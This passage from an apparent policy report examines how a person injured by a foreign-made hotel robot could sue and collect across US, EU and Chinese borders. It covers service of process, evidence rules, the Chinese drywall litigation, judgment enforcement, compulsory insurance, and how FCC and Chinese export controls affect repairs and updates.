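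The guest has a better argument than the Taiwanese company had, because the guest is an injured person suing over an accident in the state. The American integrator's claim for recourse probably falls between the two in strength. For claims under federal law, a federal court can sometimes count a foreign company's business with the whole country when deciding whether it has jurisdiction, but ordinary injury claims arise under state law.

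This step would be easier for the guest in Munich because German law lets victims sue where the injury happened. A foreign court asked to enforce the judgment may still question whether that was enough to give the German court jurisdiction.

### Delivering the lawsuit in Hangzhou

A court normally can't proceed until the defendant has formally received the lawsuit, a step called service. The United States and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which each country names an authority to receive foreign lawsuits. The guest's lawyer has the papers translated into Chinese and submits them to China's Ministry of Justice with a $95 fee. The ministry passes them to the Supreme People's Court, which sends them to a local court for delivery.

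Serving court papers on a company in China under the Hague Service Convention takes about six months on average and sometimes more than twelve, according to estimates in Harris Sliwoski's *Hague Service in China*. The law firm, which sells help with such cases, warns that a wrong address or company name can cause the request to fail. The papers need the company's registered Chinese name, and the name on the robot may be only a brand.

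The lawyer can't save time by mailing the papers, because China has objected to service by mail, as the Convention allows. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in December 2025, in a case about counterfeit "Baby Shark" products, that the Convention also forbids serving Chinese defendants by email. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants* explains the main exceptions. The Convention does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown, or if the plaintiff can serve the defendant inside the United States, for example through a subsidiary. Suing a hardware maker that has an American sales office may therefore be much quicker.

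FindLaw's text of *Kangol LLC v. Hangzhou Chuanyue Silk Import & Export Co., Ltd* shows the risk of serving a Chinese seller by email. The hat company Kangol did so, won by default when the seller did not appear, and collected part of the money from the seller's Amazon account. In May 2026 an appeals court in Chicago agreed with the New York court about email service and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the seller's address had been unknown. The seller wants its money back, and the judgment may be void if the address was known.

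European courts have also had trouble serving papers abroad. ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025) describes Panasonic's patent claim in Mannheim against a Xiaomi company in Hong Kong. Chinese authorities rejected the papers because the address did not include "Hong Kong SAR, China". The judge refused to change the address and treated the claim as served.

A properly served lawsuit continues even if the company ignores it. Under the Convention, an American court may enter judgment without proof of delivery if at least six months have passed and the plaintiff has made reasonable efforts to get that proof. But a Chinese court may refuse to enforce such a judgment if the company had no fair chance to defend itself.

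### Evidence that needs Beijing's approval

The guest must still show that the Chinese arm was defective. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids companies in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that does so risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, more than the guest's claim.

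The law covers the factory's test results for the joint sensor. It probably also covers the key for decoding the log, if that key exists only on a server in Hangzhou. It doesn't cover the log itself when that is stored on a robot in Ohio. The company can ask for approval, but the guest cannot know how long approval will take.

An American judge can order the company to produce the records anyway. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987, in a case about French aircraft makers, that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away this power, although judges should consider the other country's interests. If the company still refuses, the judge may let the jury assume the records would have hurt the company's case. This may help the guest win, but the guest still won't have the records.

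Questioning witnesses is also difficult because China does not let American lawyers do so under oath on the mainland for a US lawsuit. The lawyers usually question them in Hong Kong or elsewhere instead. In the drywall litigation described below, thirteen lawyers flew to Hong Kong in 2011 to question the maker's staff. Disputes over translation ruined the sessions, and the judge had to travel there for a second round nine months later.

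### Ten years of litigation over Chinese drywall

The best test of the whole process is the American litigation over Chinese-made plasterboard (drywall). Between 2004 and 2006, a building boom and repairs after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita caused a shortage of plasterboard in the United States, so builders used boards made in China. Some of the boards gave off sulphurous gas that smelled foul, blackened wiring and ruined appliances. Homeowners sued, and in June 2009 a judicial panel sent all the federal cases to one judge in New Orleans.

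Knauf, a German company with a factory in Tianjin, and Taishan, a Chinese company with state-owned affiliates, had made most of the boards. The two behaved differently, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana recounts in *In re Chinese-Manufactured Drywall Products Liability Litigation* (2020).

Knauf appeared in court within weeks. After losing a test case over one family's house, it agreed to repair about 50 homes as a pilot project, and in December 2011 it settled nearly all the claims against it. Homeowners could choose between full repairs and a cash payment. The court puts the value of the settlement at about $1.1 billion.

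Taishan did not appear in court, so in May 2010 the judge ordered it by default to pay $2.6 million for seven homes. On the last day for an appeal, Taishan appeared and argued that American courts had no power over it. That dispute lasted until 2014, when two panels of appeal judges ruled against the company. Taishan still refused to pay, and in July 2014 it ignored an order to come to court and answer questions about its assets.

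The judge then held Taishan in contempt. He fined it $40,000 and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. If they broke the ban, they would owe a quarter of that year's profits. Taishan returned in February 2015 and paid the $2.6 million judgment the next month. The ban probably mattered more than the fine, which was trivial for a company of that size.

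Even then, the remaining claims took almost five more years to resolve. The judge dismissed the claims against one of the affiliates, CNBM Group, because American law generally protects foreign state-owned bodies from lawsuits. A privately owned robot maker could not use that defence. In 2019 Taishan agreed to pay $248 million, and the court approved the settlement in January 2020.

After lawyers' fees and costs, about $198 million was left for the 3,948 known claimants, or roughly $50,000 each on average, and owners who came forward later could also claim a share. In the Knauf test case, the court had set the cost of repairing one house at about $137,000, so many Taishan owners received far less than their repairs cost. Associated Press' *$248 million settlement reached with Chinese drywall maker* notes that people had blamed the drywall for making them sick. The settlement paid nothing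 for illness or injury, but it ended those claims too.

Both groups made the boards in China, so the factory's location doesn't explain the difference. Knauf had an international business to protect, while Taishan had "limited or no assets" in the United States, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. The judge approved the smaller settlement largely because a bigger judgment might have been impossible to collect.

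Someone injured by a robot would probably be worse off than the property owners who sued Taishan over its drywall. The owners' lawyers and their staff recorded more than 109,000 hours on those claims from 2014 to August 2019 alone, which made sense only because thousands of people shared the cost. A claim for one broken arm would not justify even a hundredth of those hours.

The robot ban may also weaken the threat that seems to have brought Taishan back to court. A hardware maker that can still sell its older models in the United States risks losing that market, and a court can seize its money in American accounts. Once those models are obsolete and the FCC's Covered List keeps out their successors, the company has little reason to obey an Ohio judge.

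### American and European judgments in Chinese courts

If the hardware maker has no assets in the United States, the guest must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Ten years ago this had almost no chance of success. Chinese courts recognised 32 foreign judgments from 2016 to 2025, compared with two in each of the previous two decades, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Chinese Judgments Go Global*, which uses data from China Justice Observer.

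The Supreme People's Court gives a far higher figure of 972 foreign judgments recognised and enforced in 2025 alone, according to Mondaq's *JTN China Dispute Resolution Newsletter* (2026). China Justice Observer leaves out divorces, which may explain much of the gap. Neither figure measures how often applicants succeed, and many people with a foreign judgment probably never apply.

China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments, so its courts require reciprocity, meaning that each country's courts are willing to enforce the other's judgments. Chinese courts used to look for a case where the foreign country had enforced a Chinese judgment. Since 2022 they have also accepted reciprocity if the foreign country's law would allow enforcement. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment because a California court had earlier enforced one from Wuhan's province,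 as National Law Review explains. In 2025 a court in Wuxi enforced a $73 million California judgment. It refused to re-examine the facts and held that differences between the two legal systems were not grounds for refusal. The winner had waited about nine years since the California court's 2016 ruling.

A failed enforcement attempt is closer to the hotel accident because it concerned defective equipment. The American company Sunvalley won a $4.9 million default judgment in California against a Chinese supplier of solar-panel equipment. *Silence Is Not Submission* (Yu, 2025) reports that a court in Hebei refused to enforce the judgment because the contract sent disputes to arbitration in China, and the supplier had not given up its right to arbitrate by staying silent.

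The guest never signed a contract with the hardware maker, so that problem would not arise. For a Chinese court to enforce the judgment under current rules, the Ohio court must have had jurisdiction under its own law and a proper connection with the dispute. An injury in Ohio should establish that connection. The guest would still need proof that the hardware maker was properly served, and should not count on collecting punitive damages.

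The Sunvalley case suggests that an integrator that wants recourse from a Chinese hardware maker should put an arbitration clause in the purchase contract and use it instead of suing at home. China has signed the New York Convention, a treaty under which more than 170 countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, and its courts recognised 108 foreign awards in 2025. The guest can arbitrate only if the company agrees to it after the accident.

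In Europe, the victim's chances of enforcing a judgment in China depend partly on which country's court issued it. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) lists 35 countries whose treaties with China cover judgments. Ten are in the EU, including France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but Germany is not on the list. A guest injured in Paris could rely on a treaty, while the guest in Munich would need reciprocity. Chinese courts have recognised German judgments on that basis, according to Clyde & Co's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Court Judgments* (2025).

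European judges still doubt that their orders can easily be enforced in China. In 2025 the appeal court of the Unified Patent Court, which serves 18 EU countries, allowed a demand that a Chinese company provide security for legal costs, because an order to pay those costs might be hard to enforce in China. A hotel guest seeking compensation from a Chinese supplier might face the same difficulty.

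The Munich guest has no treaty to rely on against the American model maker either, but most US states have laws under which their courts enforce foreign money judgments. The model maker's best defence would be that it never did enough business in Germany for a German court to have power over it. That argument is weak if the company licensed its model to a Munich integrator, and much stronger if it only put the weights online. German courts generally enforce American awards of compensation but not punitive damages.

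### A Chinese claimant and an American model maker

If the accident happens in Shanghai instead, and the robot has a Chinese body and an American AI model, the guest can claim against the robot's Chinese seller. The American company therefore matters mainly if the seller is bankrupt or wants that company to reimburse it.

A claim against the model maker would meet fewer obstacles than the Ohio guest's claim in China. The United States does not object to service by post. American law also lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit ask a US court to order a company to hand over evidence. A Chinese claimant could obtain the model maker's test reports this way, though the judge can refuse the request. The Ohio guest has no similar way to get a Chinese company's factory records.

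American courts have enforced Chinese judgments since at least 2009, and the first major case concerned an accident. A helicopter made by the Californian company Robinson crashed into the Yangtze in 1994. The helicopter's Chinese owners sued in California, but Robinson persuaded the court that the case belonged in China and agreed to accept the Chinese courts' authority. It then failed to appear there and lost. Conflict of Laws' *Chinese Judgment Enforced in the United States* reports that a federal court in California enforced the resulting $6.5 million judgment in August 2009. A court in Wuhan later relied on this case when it enforced a Californian judgment, which made it easier for Americans to collect in China.

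A Chinese claimant could still lose if the model maker had no real business in China. Many American AI companies do not offer their services there, and a Shanghai integrator may have downloaded an open model without its maker's knowledge. American judges would probably be as reluctant to enforce a Chinese judgment against the model's maker as to let an Ohio court hear a case against the sensor maker in Shenzhen.

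American companies have also tried the broader defence that Chinese courts as a whole are not impartial. A New York judge accepted it in a case about an investment contract, but an appeals court reversed the decision because general reports about China's courts did not show that this trial had been unfair. That ruling also protects American claimants, because Chinese courts would have good reason to stop enforcing American judgments if American courts rejected all Chinese ones.

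### Agents, importers and insurers

Governments could spare victims much of this by requiring foreign suppliers to have a representative in the victim's country. A local agent, which the AI LEAD Act would require, could cut the time it takes to deliver a lawsuit from six months to a day. But an agent holds none of the company's records or money, and appointing one does not necessarily give every state's courts power over the company. An agent would have changed little in Taishan's case, because the company properly received its first lawsuits and ignored them.

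Making the importer liable, as the EU does, is more useful because the victim can sue a local company and collect from it. The importer must then try to recover the money from the foreign maker, but it is better placed to do so than the victim because it can insist on arbitration, hold back part of the price or refuse the next shipment. However, anyone can set up an importing company with almost no money and close it after the first big claim.

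Compulsory insurance deals with that weakness. The law could require every robot that works among the public to be insured, as cars are, and let the victim claim directly from the insurer. The guest in Ohio would then not need a Chinese court or records from Hangzhou. EU countries have funds that pay the victims of uninsured drivers, and similar funds could pay the victims of uninsured robots.

The cost looks manageable. In the earlier example, 2,000 hotel robots cause one €400,000 injury a year, or €200 per robot. If expenses and profit add 50%, the premium is €300 per robot a year. If the Chinese hardware maker is responsible for a fifth of the losses and never pays, its unpaid share is €80,000. That whole amount fell on one guest in the example, but spread over every robot it comes to €40 each.

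But insurers don't yet have the accident records to know whether €300 is right. A bad model update could also injure a hundred people in a week, which would cost €40 million, as much as the expected claims for this fleet over a century. The law would have to set a minimum level of cover and decide who pays beyond it. Cover for a hostile attack would probably need a government guarantee.

Insurance also gives the foreign supplier little reason to make safer parts, because someone else pays for the injuries. The insurer can try to recover its payout from the supplier, and it has more money and patience than the guest, but it faces the same courts and the same data law. It could press the supplier more effectively through premiums, by charging less for robots whose hardware maker keeps a deposit in the United States, agrees to arbitrate and lets investigators read its logs. It could also refuse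 to cover robot models that keep hurting people. Hotels can't use robots they can't insure, so even a supplier that ignores American courts would lose those sales.

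## Whether trade controls get in the way of repairs and investigations

The hotel robots in Munich and Ohio will need software updates and spare parts for years, and someone has to examine them after an accident. Some of this support must cross a border between countries that restrict trade with each other, so a rule aimed at new sales can also affect a robot already in use.

### Software updates under the US ban

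The FCC's robot ban of 28 July 2026 exempts older models. But under a rule that took effect in December 2025, makers cannot use the normal procedure for changing authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List. Sidley notes that an older robot could not have received even a security patch without special permission.

The FCC gave that permission the same day. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include updates that keep a robot working or fix a security flaw. Most updates need no paperwork. But if an update worsens the technical characteristics the maker reported to the FCC, the maker must submit test results and wait for the agency to accept the change.

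Drone makers had to wait longer for permission to issue updates. The FCC listed foreign drones on 22 December 2025 and issued the waiver allowing updates 30 days later, on 21 January 2026. It later extended the waivers for drones and routers from 2027 to 2029 (FCC), so it may well extend the one for robots too.

A robot could still lose its authorisation. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* reports that the drone maker DJI told a court in April that the FCC had revoked authorisations for 14 of DJI's existing products. The robot waiver covers only authorised models, so a robot that lost its authorisation would probably lose its updates too.

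### A model error and a weak actuator

Suppose the Ohio robot's model mistakes hands for suitcase handles, and the model maker retrains it. An update that stops the arm from hitting guests clearly mitigates harm. It also doesn't change the robot's radio signals, so the FCC probably wouldn't need to see it. An update that only teaches the robot to fold laundry is harder to justify under the waiver. A single update may well do both, and the waiver has no guidance on how to treat it.

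Suppose the gears in the shoulder actuator wear out early and the arm drops heavy suitcases. The ban doesn't cover actuators sold on their own, and the repair leaves the authorised design unchanged, so the hotel can probably fit an identical actuator, but the replacement will wear out too.

The waiver does not cover hardware changes, such as a stronger, redesigned actuator. Morrison Foerster warns that even minor changes may require an authorisation that the FCC can no longer give. According to the testing company Nemko, a robot counts as a new model if its maker changes a physical component that contains logic. An actuator has its own control electronics, so redesigning it could well make the robot a new model, while putting a better gear in the same actuator might not.

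These rules mainly restrict what makers can import and sell. It is less clear whether they would stop a mechanic from fitting a better actuator to a robot the hotel already owns, since the FCC says the ban does not affect devices people have already bought. The maker could ask for an exception like the one the FCC granted for a hardware change in October. In the meantime, it could send an update that lowers the maximum load from 20 kilograms to 10. The waiver should allow this, but the robot would then be little use for heavy luggage.

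### China's controls on legged robots

On 30 November 2026 China announced export controls on legged robots that take effect on 29 December. Exporters will need a licence for a legged robot that exceeds any one of several limits, such as a weight of 80 kilograms with its battery or a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour, according to Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be joined into a controlled machine, so the Chinese hardware maker can still export most humanoids without a licence.

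Spare parts for humanoids are probably also exempt. The announcement, which Xinhua (2026) published in full, covers a joint only if its maker designed it specially for a controlled robot and it exceeds limits for both torque and torque per kilogram. But exporters must list the specifications of products that come close to the limits, and customs can hold a shipment while it questions the declaration, which could delay a powerful humanoid actuator.

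The rules on software and technology are stricter because they cover all legged robots, including humanoids. The software includes operating systems, simulation tools and systems for training models. The technology includes designs for arms, hands and flexible joints, and methods of movement control. The announcement exempts movement control for basic research but has no exception for repairs or accident investigations.

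How trade controls would affect the hotel robot is partly inference. An update to its balance software may need a licence if that software is part of the robot's operating system. A test certificate showing that a joint sensor was five degrees off probably reveals no controlled technology, but drawings of the joint might. China's export control law also covers technology that a Chinese company gives to a foreigner inside China, so a Hangzhou engineer may need a licence to explain the controller to an American investigator even if they meet in Hangzhou.

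For the guest in Ohio, this could mean a second approval from Beijing, on top of the one the Data Security Law requires for evidence stored in China.

The commerce ministry normally has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on a licence. In the earlier example, 20 hotel robots made one dangerous movement every five days. If the correction needed a licence, they would make about a dozen more during a nine-week wait, unless the hotels switched them off.

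The ministry has promised to approve applications that meet the requirements (Yan, 2026, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*). A repair for a hotel should be easy to approve. China's general rules also have a simpler procedure for returning items that entered the country for repair or testing, which could help if the integrator sent the arm back to its maker.

### China's proposed controls on AI technology

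In October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) sorts them into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body, is not one of these groups, but a robot foundation model could count as a large model, depending on the technical definitions in the annex.

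Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before selling one of these technologies abroad or licensing it for use there. They must state the recipient, country and purpose. The proposal exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Registration can be quick. The AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it within six days of the announcement, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

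The proposal would hardly affect the Munich robot's American model, but it could complicate an investigation of a Chinese one. According to Xie and Huang (2026), the ministry explained that installing a restricted model on a customer's system abroad would count as an export, but using it through an online service or running a lightweight version on a local device would not. A Chinese model could therefore run on a robot's own computer without a licence, yet need one before a German expert could test it on a laboratory server. The expert could use the company's online service instead, but would have to trust the company to run the version involved in the accident.

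The ministry has also said that installing, adjusting or upgrading a solar-panel production line abroad can require a technology licence. So far it has said this only about solar technology, but if it treated robots the same way, a Chinese engineer might need a licence to adjust the arm in Munich.

Another set of Chinese rules from 2026 prohibits investors from sending technical staff abroad to transfer technology that China bans from export, according to The Jerusalem Post. An ordinary repair visit should not fall under this restriction.

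### Rare earths and retaliation

Strong electric motors usually contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. China has required licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them since April 2025, and it announced much wider controls that October. Mayer Brown (2025) warned that the October controls could delay shipments of parts and assemblies. China then suspended them for a year as part of a truce with the United States, but kept the April controls.

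These controls probably affect a company that makes actuators outside China more than a hotel that needs one spare part, because the company has to import the magnets, while the hotel can buy a complete Chinese actuator. If the Chinese actuator is the faulty part, the controls may make it harder for the integrator to switch to another supplier.

China also restricts particular foreign customers. In June 2026 it put 10 US entities, including the motor maker Aveox, on its export control list, which bars sending them dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses (China Daily's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). It has also listed 14 EU entities (CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*). If the integrator were on the list, the hardware maker normally could not send it any controlled software, even to fix a dangerous fault.

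According to Jiang, Xiong and Ye (2026) of the law firm Han Kun, China responded to the FCC's actions with several countermeasures, including its first national security investigation into foreign trade. OECD's *China Imposes Retaliatory Sanctions and Drone Export Controls* also describes sanctions on US entities. Neither source mentions a ban on spare parts for robots. The ministry says the later controls on legged robots are about military uses and non-proliferation.

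### US controls on chips, models and technical help

American export controls can block help with repairs to foreign organisations. Companies need a licence to supply American goods, software or technology to any foreign organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Technology here includes the information needed to repair a product.

If the United States added the Chinese hardware maker to the Entity List, the Ohio integrator could still buy its actuators, but would need a licence to send a broken arm back to Hangzhou for testing, because US export rules cover goods shipped from the United States wherever they were made. The integrator might also need a licence to send a detailed engineering report. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put off listing more than 100 Chinese companies, according to a bulletin from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026).

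In September 2025 the United States extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. The United States suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. If it applied again, a parts maker could lose American technical help because of who owns it.

US chip controls mainly concern powerful data-centre processors, so they are unlikely to prevent a repair in Ohio or Munich. They could matter if investigators shipped the robot's American computer to China, because US licensing for exports there has become stricter, according to the Shenzhen centre's August bulletin. But a robot's computer is much less powerful than the processors these rules were written for.

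The United States can also cut off customers in friendly countries. The Shenzhen centre reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models. By early July the department had revoked an export control order on Anthropic's main models, according to the centre's July bulletin. A similar order on a robot's AI model could stop its American maker from sending a corrected version to Munich or letting a German expert run the old one.

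The table separates what the main rules say from their probable effects on the hotel robots.

| Control | What the rule says | Probable effect after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| FCC waiver | Allows safety updates but not hardware changes | A corrected model is allowed; a redesigned actuator probably needs an exception |
| China's legged-robot controls | Exempt most two-legged robots, but not software and technology designed for them | Spare parts can be shipped; design data and engineers' explanations may need a licence |
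| China's AI proposal | Requires registration before companies license listed technologies abroad | Little effect on an American model; an expert may struggle to get a closed Chinese one |
| US Entity List | Requires a licence to supply listed companies | No effect unless the hardware maker is listed; then returning a failed part needs a licence |

### Lessons from Huawei and Kaspersky

The United States has twice had to decide what to do about products that customers already owned. In May 2019 it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. Rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment, and many people owned its phones, which ran Google's Android software. Within days the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep supporting existing networks and phones.

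The licence lasted 90 days at first, and the department kept extending it until August 2020. Under it, Google could update older Huawei phones but could not supply its apps for new ones. When the licence ended, the department kept a narrow permanent exception for research into security flaws in existing networks. A government can therefore restrict a supplier and still let engineers exchange safety information. But the short extensions made it hard for phone companies to plan, and a hotel could face the same uncertainty if its robot updates depended on 90-day licences.

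The department was stricter with Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In June 2024 it banned new sales from 20 July and all updates from 29 September, because it feared that Russia could use the software to spy on Americans or install malicious code. Customers could legally keep the program, but without updates it would soon stop recognising new threats. Kaspersky moved many American customers to another company's product, and some complained that the new program had appeared on their computers without their consent.

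Switching a robot to another software supplier would be much harder than switching antivirus programs, which do roughly the same job on any computer. A humanoid's balance software has to fit its particular weight, joints and sensors. An American company might need months to write a replacement, and a mistake could make the robot fall on someone. A 100-day deadline like the one set for Kaspersky would probably force most hotels to scrap their robots or run them without updates.

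### When the supplier is the danger

Supporters of strict controls would say that some robots are safer without updates from their makers, even if some ordinary faults go unfixed, because the update channel could also deliver a hostile command. Controls can also remove from the market a supplier that keeps selling robots with known security flaws.

This argument works well when a supplier is known to be compromised, but it fits the FCC's policy poorly. The FCC banned new models partly to prevent remote takeover, yet it lets makers keep sending updates to older ones. It seems to consider unpatched robots the greater risk for now. That is probably right for ordinary faults, which are certain to occur, but the waiver doesn't require independent checks of the updates, so it gives little protection against an attack.

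Independent checks would partly solve both problems. The hardware maker would send each update to the integrator or an approved laboratory, which would test it on a robot and then sign it digitally. The robot would install only signed updates. A well-hidden attack could still get through, but the hardware maker could no longer change every robot within minutes. Urgent patches would arrive later, so the laboratory would need a fast procedure for them.

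If a government considers even checked updates too dangerous, it would do better to remove the robots and compensate their owners than to leave them in lobbies unpatched. The United States took that approach with Huawei equipment in its telephone networks, although the money arrived slowly.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to start talks on AI around President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026. Axios reported that the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. It described the talks as a "super intelligence" dialogue, so the governments probably had more dangerous events in mind than an accident such as a broken arm in a hotel.

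The channel could still help with some robot faults. If a model update made humanoid robots in several American cities swing their arms at people, American officials could send Chinese officials the update's version number, the robot type and the time of each accident. The Chinese officials could warn hotels that use the same robots and help work out whether the cause was a bug or an attack. They could also quickly approve the release of factory records.

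But neither government seems to have said that private companies or accident investigators can use the channel. Officials might also withhold details that reveal a security weakness, and they would have little time for individual injuries. Ordinary faults, such as a sensor that has drifted out of calibration, therefore need a more routine system run by product safety regulators.

Since 2006, the EU has sent Chinese authorities alerts about dangerous products made in China, and they can trace the manufacturer and tell the EU what they did. German regulators could use this system to report the arm in Munich, but it doesn't cover the American model and would not by itself give the Chinese hardware maker an export licence for a repair. The two governments could agree to fast-track licences for corrections to faults reported this way. China says it is willing to discuss how its export controls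 work in practice, and faster repairs for hotel robots would be a fairly easy request to grant.
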